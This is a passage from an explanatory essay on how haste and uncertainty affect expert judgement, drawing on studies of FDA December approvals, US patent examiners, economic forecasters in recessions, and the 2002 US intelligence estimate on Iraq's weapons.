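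These reports come from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and a popular drug gets more of them because more people take it. Adjusting for market size in the American data did not change the result. The December drugs also did not seem harder to assess. They were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and they had not been under review for unusually long.

Companies might also time weak applications to come up for decision in a busy month. To test this, Cohen and colleagues used submission dates to work out which drugs were due for a decision in December. Those drugs had no more reports than others, so the companies' timing does not explain the pattern. The result also slightly weakens the desk-clearing explanation, because if reviewers are careless in December, drugs due then should have more reports, unless many of them were decided in other months. The evidence is strong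 that there is a December rush, but only moderately strong that the rush itself makes drugs more dangerous.

### Patent examiners who lose time at promotion

Conditions at the US Patent and Trademark Office are closer to an experiment. An examiner there decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, and gets a set number of hours for each application, depending on the technical field and her pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%, so an examiner at GS-14, the top of the usual scale, gets about half the time she had at GS-7. The allowance falls from 45 hours to 23 in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 20 to 10 in compound tools, one of the simplest.

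Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to measure the effect of review time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers, using data on more than a million applications. Simply comparing senior examiners with junior ones would mislead, because lenient people may be more likely to win promotion or stay in the job. Lenient temperament stays with an examiner at every grade, so it cannot explain a change in the same person after promotion.

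An examiner also gains experience as she is promoted, and that could change her decisions too. But promotions do not follow a fixed timetable. Two examiners with six years' experience may be at different grades and have different amounts of time, which makes it possible to estimate the effects of grade and experience separately. The table shows both estimates of how much an examiner's grant rate rises after GS-7, in percentage points. Overall, the office granted 68% of the applications.

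| Pay grade | Hours per application (artificial intelligence) | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The grant rate rises at every step in both columns. The second estimate is safer because it does not count the effects of experience as effects of having less time. When Frakes and Wasserman looked only at examiners they could follow from GS-7 to GS-14, the rise was again about 10 points.

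Easier applications cannot explain much of this rise, because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group of examiners in the same field. When they don't, they consider matters such as an examiner's backlog, not the merits of the invention. Weaker supervision is a more plausible alternative, since senior examiners gain the right to sign off their own decisions. But they gain it only at the last promotions, and grant rates also rise at the earlier ones. Another possibility is that examiners who grant more patents get through more work and are promoted as a result. In that case the rise might start before the promotion, but Frakes and Wasserman found signs of a jump in the grant rate at the promotion itself.

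Examiners also checked applications less thoroughly when they had less time. To decide whether an invention is new, an examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, for anything similar. On average, examiners found 55% of the prior art that an American patent lists, and the applicant supplied the rest. With less time, they found a smaller share and became less likely to reject an invention as obvious. Such rejections take especially long because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents to make the case.

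A higher grant rate could be an improvement if junior examiners are too strict. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar rules but spend more on each application. The patents that American examiners granted after a promotion cut their review time were less likely to be approved there. The foreign offices can also make mistakes, but an American examiner's promotion gives them no reason to be stricter.

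In the drift-diffusion model, haste causes errors in both directions, but at the patent office it mainly causes wrong approvals, because the law presumes an application is valid. An examiner who runs out of time before writing down a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. Drug reviewers have no such rule, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that they also lean towards approval under pressure. The public can count approvals straight away, while a rejection angers the company and sometimes patients, and nobody sees the injuries it prevented.

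### The cost of slower review

Patients who wait for a drug can also die. The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News, so useful drugs reached patients more than a year sooner. The deadlines were not the only cause, since the fees also paid for more reviewers. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, adds that strict standards may leave patients with fewer new drugs in the long run. Neither drug study can measure these losses, because both count only the harm from approved drugs, and no database of side effects includes patients who died while a good drug was under review.

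Cohen and colleagues made a rough estimate of the deaths linked to rushed approvals. About 77 drugs a year are approved in December in the United States and the European Union. The researchers took an average of 1,200 side-effect reports per drug and assumed that haste added another 20% and that 7.6% of those extra reports were deaths. That gives about 1,400 deaths for each year's December approvals, and other plausible assumptions raise the total to as many as 9,000. The estimate assumes that haste caused all the extra reports and that the drugs caused the deaths, neither of which is certain.

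The lower figure works out at about 18 deaths per drug. Suppose one more month of review would prevent all of them. The delay would then save lives overall only if the drug would have saved fewer than 18 people in that month, or about 220 a year. A breakthrough for a common cancer might well save more, in which case a hurried approval would be better than a late one, but a tenth drug for high blood pressure probably would not save that many. On this reasoning the FDA is right to set shorter deadlines for priority drugs, because delay harms their patients more.

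The same reasoning does not justify a December rush, which speeds up whichever drugs happen to be under review. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit approvals in any month to twice the recent average. Alternatively, they could hold back drugs approved just before the break and review them again in early January, which would delay patients' access by only a few weeks.

Patent applicants may wait several years for a decision, but an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each application, so most of the delay is time in the queue. Frakes and Wasserman have proposed giving examiners more time, and IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their estimate that doubling examiners' time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points. That is the highest estimate in their study, and the one that allows for experience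 is about 10 points. Doubling the hours would also halve the number of decisions the same number of examiners could make and lengthen the queue, so the patent office would have to hire many more people. In 2010 the office added two hours to the time allowed for every application, after leaving the allowances largely unchanged since 1976.

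## Economic forecasters in recessions and crises

Economic forecasters mostly have as much time as usual in a crisis but must judge a fast-changing economy, whereas drug reviewers and patent examiners had less time to judge files that stayed the same. Consensus Economics, a company, polls private forecasters every month or two, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, publishes forecasts every April and October, whether the economy is booming or collapsing. If forecasts get worse in a slump, haste is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The harder task is keeping track of an economy that can go from growth to contraction within a few months.

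### The record in 153 recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts of economic growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. For each year, they tracked the average private forecast from January of the previous year to December of that year.

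| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (out of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 |

In April of the year before a recession, forecasters expected growth of about 3% on average. Forecasts of growth made in April for the following year gave almost no reassurance, because a recession followed 11.4% of them, while 11.7% of all years were recession years.

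Forecasts for recession years looked normal until about the middle of the year before. Forecasters then cut them in steps, reaching the actual figure only around December of the recession year. For the United States in 2009, the average forecast went from about 3% growth in January 2008 to a contraction of about 3% two years later, roughly matching the outcome. Forecasters usually revised their forecasts in the right direction, and between April and October of the year before the recession they had already lowered them in 134 of the 153 cases. But they also tended to lower their forecasts slowly in ordinary years, so an early cut was only a weak warning of recession.

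The IMF missed almost the same number of recessions as the private forecasters at every date.

Of these 153 recessions, 40 happened in 2009, when the global financial crisis hit most of the countries at once, so they can't be counted as 153 separate tests. The crisis also makes it hard to say whether forecasters improved. By April of the recession year, private forecasters had predicted 25 of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 59 of the 83 from 2008 on. But by April 2009 the crisis had dominated the news for more than six months, and forecasting a recession took little skill.

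### What the best possible forecaster would have missed

The table makes forecasters look worse than they were, because it picks out years by how they ended. Suppose that growth is 3.5% in an ordinary year and −2.5% in a recession. A perfect judge of the evidence sees some warning signs and correctly puts the chance of a recession at 35%. The growth forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

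0.65 × 3.5 + 0.35 × (−2.5) = 1.4

Suppose a forecaster sees a 35% chance of a recession in which output falls by 2.5%, and expects growth of 3.5% otherwise. She forecasts the probability-weighted average, which is growth of 1.4%. This is 3.9 points too high if the recession comes and 2.1 points too low if it doesn't. Over many such years the errors cancel out, but her forecasts for the recession years will all be far too optimistic. She will not forecast a fall in output until the chance of a recession passes 58%. *The Quality of Economic Forecasts in Times of Extraordinary Crises* (Scheiblecker, 2025) similarly notes that under uncertainty a forecast of ordinary trend growth minimises the error.

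Much of the error in the year before a recession may therefore be unavoidable. An and colleagues also looked at 175 booms, years of unusually high growth for the country. Forecasters missed those too, and even in December of the boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues suggest that some economic models cannot produce big swings away from normal growth. A perfect forecaster would also have missed many booms a year ahead, for the same reason she would have missed recessions. By December, however, most of the year's data are available, so hindsight is a poor explanation for a gap of 1.5 points. Later revisions to the official statistics may account for some of it.

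Sudden financial crises do not seem to explain why forecasters missed recessions. When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern was very similar.

### Why average forecasts move in small steps

A better test for avoidable error uses every year, good or bad, and asks whether anyone could have predicted the errors from information available at the time. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed comparing the error in the average forecast with its latest revision:

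outcome − new forecast = c + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

The constant c captures any general optimism or pessimism. If b is zero, the revision doesn't help predict the remaining error. A positive b means the average forecast moves too little. Suppose that b is 0.5 and c is zero, and that forecasters have just cut their average growth forecast from 2% to 1%. The best guess is then that growth will be half a point lower still, at 0.5%. Economists call this sluggishness *information rigidity*. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found it to be pervasive among professional forecasters in the United States and other countries.

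The average can be sluggish even if every forecaster is doing her job perfectly. In the tracking model, each judge moves a fraction K of the way towards her latest reading, and holds back because the reading is noisy. If a hundred judges have separate readings, the noise mostly cancels out in their average, but each of them has still held back. The average then covers only a fraction K of the distance to the truth and leaves 1 − K uncovered, so that

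b = (1 − K) / K

Even with the best K for each world, b is positive, at about 9.5 in the slow world and 0.6 in the fast one. A positive b therefore shows that somebody who saw all the forecasts could have improved on their average, but not that any one forecaster revised their forecast too little.

Studies of individual forecasters can separate delay caused by the data from delay caused by the forecasters themselves. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, found that people adjust only gradually to new information and stay anchored to their own past forecasts for inflation, unemployment, growth and interest rates. He concluded that the evidence on individuals decisively rejects the standard models in which forecasters merely lack information. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, instead describe professionals who leave their inflation forecasts unchanged for a while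 and then revise them by a large amount. The average forecast can still move smoothly if forecasters make these revisions at different times. In either case, part of the delay comes from the forecasters and not from the data.

*Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that forecasters do not keep making the same predictable errors, because the economy changes in ways that nobody can foresee. A pattern found in thirty years of data may have been invisible, or even absent, in any particular year. This objection is strongest for regime changes, which even the best judge needs time to recognise. It is weaker against Fuhrer's result, which held across many variables and forecast horizons and accounted for the other information in the surveys at the time.

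### Whether forecasters react faster in a recession

An and colleagues used a related test that needs no data on outcomes. If forecasters take in news fully, one revision should not predict the next. But when the average private forecast fell by one point between October and April, it typically fell by another 0.35 of a point by the following October. For IMF forecasts, the further fall was typically 0.21 of a point.

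By a rough calculation, smoothing explains a good part of forecasters' lateness once a recession is under way, but very little of their failure to see it coming. Between October and April, private forecasters cut their figures for recession years by 2.8 points on average, and their forecasts were still 2.0 points too high. The 0.35 rule would have taken off nearly one more point, about half the remaining error. The autumn before, forecasters had cut only about one point, so the rule would have removed some 0.4 of a point from an overestimate of 4.8.

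The calculation assumes that forecasters are as sluggish in recessions as at other times, which is probably wrong. When An and colleagues estimated rigidity separately for recession years, the figure for private forecasts fell from 0.35 to 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They cite earlier studies, by Coibion and Gorodnichenko for the United States and by Jonas Dovern for a large group of countries, that also found less rigidity in downturns. If so, forecasters do what the tracking model recommends, which is to raise K when the world changes faster.

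This does not establish that rigidity disappears. The reported significance level implies a margin of error from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, and 0.3 would be nearly as much rigidity as in ordinary years. The estimate also depends on comparing recessions with one another. It measures whether the recessions with the biggest forecast cuts by April also had the biggest cuts afterwards, and doesn't take into account that forecasters cut their figures repeatedly in nearly all of them.

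Even when forecasters react faster, they may lag behind for some time, and a short recession can end before they catch up. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, estimated that half of the error in the average forecast takes six months to a year to disappear after a shock to the economy.

### System neglect

Laboratory experiments suggest one reason why people underreact to change in some settings and overreact in others. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Massey and Wu ran three experiments in which people had to notice that a hidden process had changed. Participants reacted mainly to the signals they saw and too little to the system that produced them, meaning how often the process changed and how reliable each signal was. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*. Underreaction was most common when the system was unstable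 and the signals were clear, and overreaction was most common when the system was stable and the signals were noisy.

An example with an urn shows how one habit can cause both mistakes. The urn holds mostly red balls, but before each draw somebody may secretly swap it for one with mostly blue balls. The first ball you draw is blue, and you have to judge how likely it is that the swap has happened.

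| | Chance of a swap before each draw | Share of balls in the urn's main colour | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable system, clear signal | 20% | 90% | 69% |
| Stable system, noisy signal | 2% | 60% | 3% |

The signal is the same in both rows, but the right answers are very different. Someone who thinks mainly about the blue ball might say 30% both times, which is much too low in the unstable system and much too high in the stable one.

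In the tracking model, such a person would use a similar K in every setting. With K = 0.3 in both worlds, her typical error is 0.43 in the slow world, where the best possible is 0.31, and 1.07 in the fast world, where the best possible is 0.79. She makes the same kinds of error as the two judges who carried the wrong K from one world into the other, but hers are smaller. Her errors arise because she never adjusts enough to any setting, whereas those judges had learned a habit that suited one of the worlds.

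System neglect does not fit the economists' record very well. Recessions are rare and their early signs are unreliable, so system neglect predicts overreaction and frequent false alarms before a recession. An and colleagues found only eight false alarms in 1,153 years at the earliest date. The theory fits better once output has begun to fall. The signals are then clear and the economy is changing fast, so it predicts underreaction, and forecasters do lag behind. But their rigidity seems to decline at this stage, which suggests that professionals adjust to the system at least partly. They also have statistical models and decades of data, which most laboratory participants lack.

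### Forecasts made in the middle of a crisis

Austrian forecasters reacted very differently to two slumps only four years apart. Scheiblecker followed the forecasts of six institutions for the Austrian economy. In December 2019 they expected growth of around 1.5% in 2020. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they forecast a fall of over 2%. By June, about three months later, they forecast a fall of between 5.5% and 7.5%, close to the first official figure, a fall of 6.8%, published in 2021.

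Austria entered a recession around the turn of 2022–23, its longest since the Second World War. Although no new shock hit the economy in 2024, forecasting institutions repeatedly lowered their growth forecasts for that year between December 2022 and December 2024, by a total of 1.75 to 2.75 percentage points. Scheiblecker calls these revisions hesitant and only gradual.

The signals were much clearer in the first slump, when governments announced lockdowns and shops visibly closed. In the long recession, business surveys improved several times and then got worse again, so a forecaster who cut her figures sharply after each bad survey would have had to raise them after each good one. Something similar happened in early 2022, when the institutions lowered their forecasts after Russia invaded Ukraine and then went back to roughly their original figures, which turned out to be nearly right. Caution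 about 2024 was therefore reasonable at first. It became harder to defend as the cuts continued, since a long run of revisions in one direction is what the rigidity test is designed to detect, though a single run may also be bad luck.

Official data also become less reliable in a crisis. Scheiblecker cites evidence that statistical offices in the G20 countries revised their growth figures more heavily around the 2008–09 crisis. In the tracking model, noise and the pace of change therefore rise together, and they push the best K in opposite directions.

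Forecasts for countries in severe financial trouble still have some value. Eicher, Kuenzel and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasts in Times of Crises*, tested the forecasts that IMF economists made when they approved 156 rescue programmes in 84 countries. For most of the economic variables examined, the IMF predicted the direction of change better than a rule that always predicts a rise or always predicts a fall. This is an easy test, and forecasts for two thirds of the key variables failed a stricter one, in which errors must not be predictable from the forecast itself. If high growth forecasts are regularly too high, for example, a user could improve them by lowering them. The failures came mainly from low-income countries, which may have faced larger shocks and had poorer data. Eicher and colleagues did not run the same tests on calm years, so their results do not show how much of the problem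 the crises caused.

Forecasts made later in the year were also not consistently better, although more of the year's data should have been available. One possible reason is that the usual economic relationships change in a crisis. Eicher and colleagues cite Blanchard and Leigh's finding that changes in taxes and government spending affect growth more strongly than usual in a crisis. An economist who relied on the usual relationship would underestimate the damage from spending cuts, even if she knew the exact size of the cuts.

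### When experts are worth more in bad times

Forecasters can become more useful in a crisis even if their errors grow, provided the alternatives get worse faster. In *Economic forecasting in a pandemic*, Chow and Choy (2022) compared professional forecasts of Singapore's growth with those of a simple statistical model that predicts growth from its own recent values. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, and the forecasters' error as a share of the model's.

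| Period and horizon | Forecasters | Simple model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times, one year | 3.26 | 4.24 | 77% |
| Financial crisis, one year | 5.03 | 5.22 | 96% |
| Pandemic, one year | 3.44 | 7.46 | 46% |
| Normal times, two years | 3.60 | 4.35 | 83% |
| Financial crisis, two years | 11.10 | 6.93 | 160% |
| Pandemic, two years | 5.28 | 7.88 | 67% |

In the financial crisis, the forecasters improved very little on the model one year ahead and did much worse than it two years ahead. In the pandemic, their errors were slightly larger than in normal times at one year and almost 50% larger at two, but they beat the model by a wider margin than in normal times at both horizons. The periods are too short for tests of statistical significance, and the pandemic covers only two years of growth. Still, the contrast makes sense, because forecasters can anticipate that shops will reopen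 when a lockdown ends, which a model based only on past growth cannot do.

During the financial crisis, the Singapore forecasts were on average 8 points too low. The forecasters' biggest mistake was therefore underestimating the recovery rather than missing the slump, though both are failures to track the economy.

Benchimol and El-Shagi (2020), in *Forecast Performance in Times of Terrorism*, compared experts' forecasts of Israel's inflation and exchange rate from 2000 to 2017 with forecasts implied by market prices. Both sets of forecasts became significantly less accurate in periods of frequent terrorist attacks. The experts were more accurate than the markets overall, and their advantage was largest when attacks were frequent.

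The average also hides differences between forecasters. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, studied the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters and found that some did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. An institution that picks its advisers by their record in quiet years may therefore pick the wrong ones for a crisis. Picking them by their record in crises would be difficult, because crises are rare and few forecasters have been through enough of them to show that they forecast well in those conditions.

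### Reasons not to forecast a recession

Forecasters may also see a recession coming and choose not to predict it. Suppose a false alarm would hurt an economist's reputation three times as much as a missed recession, because people would remember the false alarm, while most of her colleagues would miss the recession too. She then does best to predict a recession only when she thinks it is at least 75% likely. Her published forecast will be too optimistic, even if her private judgement is excellent.

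This would explain why false alarms are so rare, but a perfect forecaster would also raise few of them, because they would predict a recession only when it was more likely than not. The missed booms are some evidence against a special fear of predicting bad news, and An and colleagues take them as support for the view that forecasters lack information, not incentives. However, a general fear of standing out would make forecasters miss both booms and recessions. The close match between IMF and private forecasts suggests that incentives matter little, since IMF officials and bank economists have different employers and different reasons to please them, but the two groups may instead be copying each other.

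It is difficult to prove that forecasters copy each other. Chow and Choy report that Singapore's forecasters herded in both the financial crisis and the pandemic, because their forecasts did not differ significantly from the average forecast. But differences from an average cancel out whether or not anyone copies, and forecasters who read the same news will reach similar conclusions independently. Chow and Choy have better evidence that forecasters followed the government. Only one of nine growth forecasts fell outside the official range in the pandemic, compared with six of eight in the financial crisis. The forecasts were also more accurate in the pandemic. Following the government may have been sensible then, because it was deciding who could go to work.

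Some optimism seems to depend on who makes the forecast. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) found systematic differences in optimism between the IMF officials who lead its work on individual countries. If two officials would give different forecasts for the same economy, at least one of them is making an avoidable error. They also found that after over-optimistic forecasts, governments and private borrowers took on more debt and a recession became more likely. Forecasters can also be blamed for their optimism. At the end of 2024, Austria's chancellor, Karl Nehammer, partly blamed economists for a budget shortfall, saying they had been too optimistic for too long, according to VOL.AT's *Wifo-Boss*.

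Asking forecasters for probabilities makes it easier for them to report a risk without predicting that it will happen. Singapore's central bank has collected probability forecasts of growth since 2001. When the pandemic struck, the forecasters spread their probabilities over a much wider range of outcomes than before, and a slightly wider one than during the financial crisis. A single growth figure would not have shown how unsure they were.

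## The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons

American intelligence analysts had far less time in the autumn of 2002 than economic forecasters usually do, and they had lost their best source of information about Iraq when United Nations weapons inspectors left in 1998. In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

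Two American inquiries investigated what went wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq concluded that the agencies had got almost nothing right except that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

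### Nineteen days

On 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war, Senator Richard Durbin asked for an intelligence estimate. Three more members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made similar requests by 17 September. The intelligence agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, and the committee later criticised them for waiting until senators asked.

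Work on the estimate began by 12 September 2002. The agencies received a draft on 23 September, their analysts met for one day on the 25th, and the agency heads approved the final text on 1 October. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which manages such estimates, told Senate staff that 60 days would count as very fast and that three to six months was typical. During the Suez crisis of 1956, officials drafted an estimate in about half an hour and approved it within a few hours, but it dealt only with Soviet intentions. The 2002 estimate covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them.

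To save time, the officers in charge assembled much of the text from papers the agencies had already written. They also skipped the usual review by peers and by a panel of outside experts. The vice chairman thought this had made no difference, because outsiders would have been "an amen chorus". He was wrong about at least one central claim, since most nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and its laboratories rejected it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also found no sign that anyone had used a "red team", a group assigned to attack the prevailing view.

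### How Curveball's story reached the estimate

In 2000 the Pentagon's human intelligence service began circulating reports from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. He claimed to have worked as an engineer on seven mobile plants for making biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said. He spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters translated this into another European language, and American officers translated that into English.

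According to the WMD Commission, the Pentagon's service abdicated its responsibility to vet Curveball. The only American official who met him before the war was a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. Curveball had a terrible hangover at their meeting in May 2000, and the specialist wondered whether he was an alcoholic. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also noted inconsistencies in Curveball's reports, but the officer who handled those reports did not remember this warning when Senate staff later asked him about it.

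In satellite images, analysts found the sites that Curveball had described but no sign of the mobile plants. Finding the sites seemed to support his story, but it confirmed only that he knew some buildings, which he could have known without working on a weapon.

In December 2000 the agencies still described the mobile production plants as unconfirmed and attributed the reports of them to a single source. By October 2002 they wrote that Iraq "has" such facilities, according to multiple sources, though Curveball still supplied most of the detail. The estimate also cited evidence that Iraq had considered mobile fermentation in the mid-1990s, but this did not show that it had built anything. Another defector cited in the estimate, who was linked to an exile group called the Iraqi National Congress, had described mobile laboratories for research, not production plants. The DIA had issued a notice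 in May 2002 that some of his information was "pure fabrication". The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling a report once its source had lost credibility, so analysts could keep relying on it.

False corroboration can make a claim seem much more certain than it is. Suppose that the plants have a 50% chance of existing, and that a source is three times as likely to report them if they exist than if they don't. One report raises the chance that they exist to 75%. Four independent reports raise it to almost 99%, or odds of 81 to 1. If three of the four add no information, the chance is still 75%. If the remaining source would have told the same story whether or not the plants existed, the chance stays at 50%.

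False corroboration also helped to defeat the one sceptic who had met Curveball, a specialist who questioned the reliability of the sources. The CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons dismissed his concerns on the ground that several sources had reported the programme and the specialist had not seen all their reports. But an analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau later told Senate staff that, without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy suitable components.

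### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear claim depended mainly on 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. In April 2001 they told senior officials that the tubes had little other use.

Analysts at the Department of Energy, the government's main source of expertise in nuclear technology, disagreed the next day. The tubes were only half as wide as the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990, and the size of the order suggested ordinary weapons. By August the analysts had established that Iraq already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in an 81-millimetre rocket.

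The CIA's case included an error that a careful comparison would have exposed. In July 2001 its analysts wrote that the tubes matched a centrifuge design the German scientist Gernot Zippe had published in the 1950s. But the walls of the tubes were more than three times as thick as in any of Zippe's designs, and the tubes were more than twice as long. CIA and DIA analysts repeated the claim for the next year and a half.

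Their reasoning also got little scrutiny from people who might have corrected it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes by July 2002 without adding any new argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

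The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, supported the CIA, judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The WMD Commission found that the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them. The centre also thought the alloy unusual for a rocket, but Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in theirs. The CIA became more confident because these experts agreed with it, although they had not checked the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, the most relevant fact.

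In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. On 16 September the agency gave outside contractors a stack of its own material. A day later, without having consulted the Department of Energy, the contractors reported that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed wrong for rockets.

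The estimate took its majority view of the tubes from a CIA paper. It presented the objections of the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau in separate boxes, so anyone who read the whole document could find the right answer. The State Department's bureau also rejected the broader conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy accepted that conclusion for other reasons, which made its dissent on the tubes look less important.

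### Whether more time would have helped

The two inquiries considered haste a minor factor in the failure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that more time might have helped correct minor inaccuracies, but that lack of time had caused none of the fundamental flaws. The WMD Commission wrote only that time pressure "may have hampered" the normal review. But Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, called the estimate "a rushed and sloppy product". These views are compatible, since haste could have made the estimate sloppy without causing its fundamental flaws.

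The dates of the mistakes help separate the two. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a schedule of several months could have changed.

| Mistake | When it arose | Would more time have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody vetted Curveball | From 2000 | Only if someone had insisted on vetting him |
| Analysts matched the tubes to the wrong centrifuge | July 2001 | Possibly, through outside reviewers |
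| The estimate cited a known fabricator | After May 2002 | Probably |
| Authors wrote that Iraq "has" weapons, not "we assess" that it has them | September 2002 | Very probably |
| Authors gave no caveat about Iraq's alleged search for uranium | September 2002 | Very probably |
| A dissent about uranium appeared in the section on tubes | September 2002 | Almost certainly |
| Analysts dismissed what new inspections found | From November 2002 | No, the estimate was already out |

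The mistakes that began in September 2002 were mostly in wording, and the analysts blamed some of them on the schedule. A CIA nuclear analyst said the pace was one reason the caveat about uranium was missing. A State Department analyst said that with more time the summary at the front would have matched the body of the estimate better, and that many readers never get beyond the summary.

These errors presented a belief as a fact when Congress needed to know how sure the agencies were, so "minor inaccuracies" seems too mild a description. With more time, the agencies would probably have produced a more hesitant estimate, and some senators might have read it differently.

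Most analysts also said their main conclusions would have stayed the same. This is weak evidence, because people tend to defend their judgements, but events before and after the deadline support the analysts' claim. The CIA had a year and a half to compare the tubes with Iraq's rocket. It turned down the Italian specifications because it was sure of the answer, not because it was busy.

The agencies' handling of the uranium claim is even harder to blame on haste. In October 2002 they received documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The documents were forgeries, and a State Department analyst warned that something was wrong with them. Neither the CIA nor the DIA examined them closely enough to notice the forgery. On 4 February 2003 the United States gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which reported 27 days later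 that they were fakes.

The agencies handled new evidence just as poorly. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of biological weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had named. The nuclear inspectors found that the evidence fitted Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets. CIA analysts suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, an explanation that could be used to dismiss any inspection that found nothing.

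Doubts about Curveball met similar resistance after the deadline had passed. The specialist who had met him wrote down his concerns on 4 February 2003, the day before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council, but they never reached Powell. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the CIA moved two analysts out of their posts for "causing waves" about Curveball. One of them had reported serious doubts from Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003, when lack of time was no longer an excuse.

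One clear error caused by haste occurred during the committee's own inquiry. In December 2003 the Pentagon's human intelligence service told the committee that Curveball had never claimed that his project made biological agents. It withdrew the statement a month later. The officer who wrote it had handled the reports himself, but he explained that he had misread some of them in his hurry to answer.

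### An old assumption and worse evidence

The assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons dated from the 1991 Gulf War. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before that war and were determined not to repeat the mistake. They relied heavily on UN inspectors for information until 1998, and afterwards had to make do with satellite images, fragmentary reports of purchases, and informants who had left the country.

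In the tracking model, this is a rise in noise, and the best response is to give each new report less weight. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that analysts instead played down or ignored the extra uncertainty, which resembles system neglect. The analysts had also expected Iraq to resume its programmes once the inspectors left, so ambiguous purchases looked like confirmation.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), considered the assumption reasonable. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and endured years of sanctions that he could have ended by cooperating. His behaviour made more sense if he had something to hide. Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion. If he is right, a few more months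 of work would probably not have reversed their conclusion either.

The WMD Commission likewise accepted that some of the error was unavoidable, since only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm. Suppose that a perfect reading of the evidence gave a 70% chance that Iraq had banned weapons. Iraq had none, so that forecast would have a squared error of 0.49, compared with 1 for a claim of certainty that it had them. About half of the error in the claim of certainty would then be avoidable, and that half would come entirely from overconfidence.

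Jervis's argument is weaker for the nuclear programme. The purpose of the tubes was largely a technical question, and the facts needed to answer it were available. The State Department's intelligence bureau had the same deadline as the CIA and much the same evidence, but it applied a stricter standard of proof and found no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

### Routine forecasts

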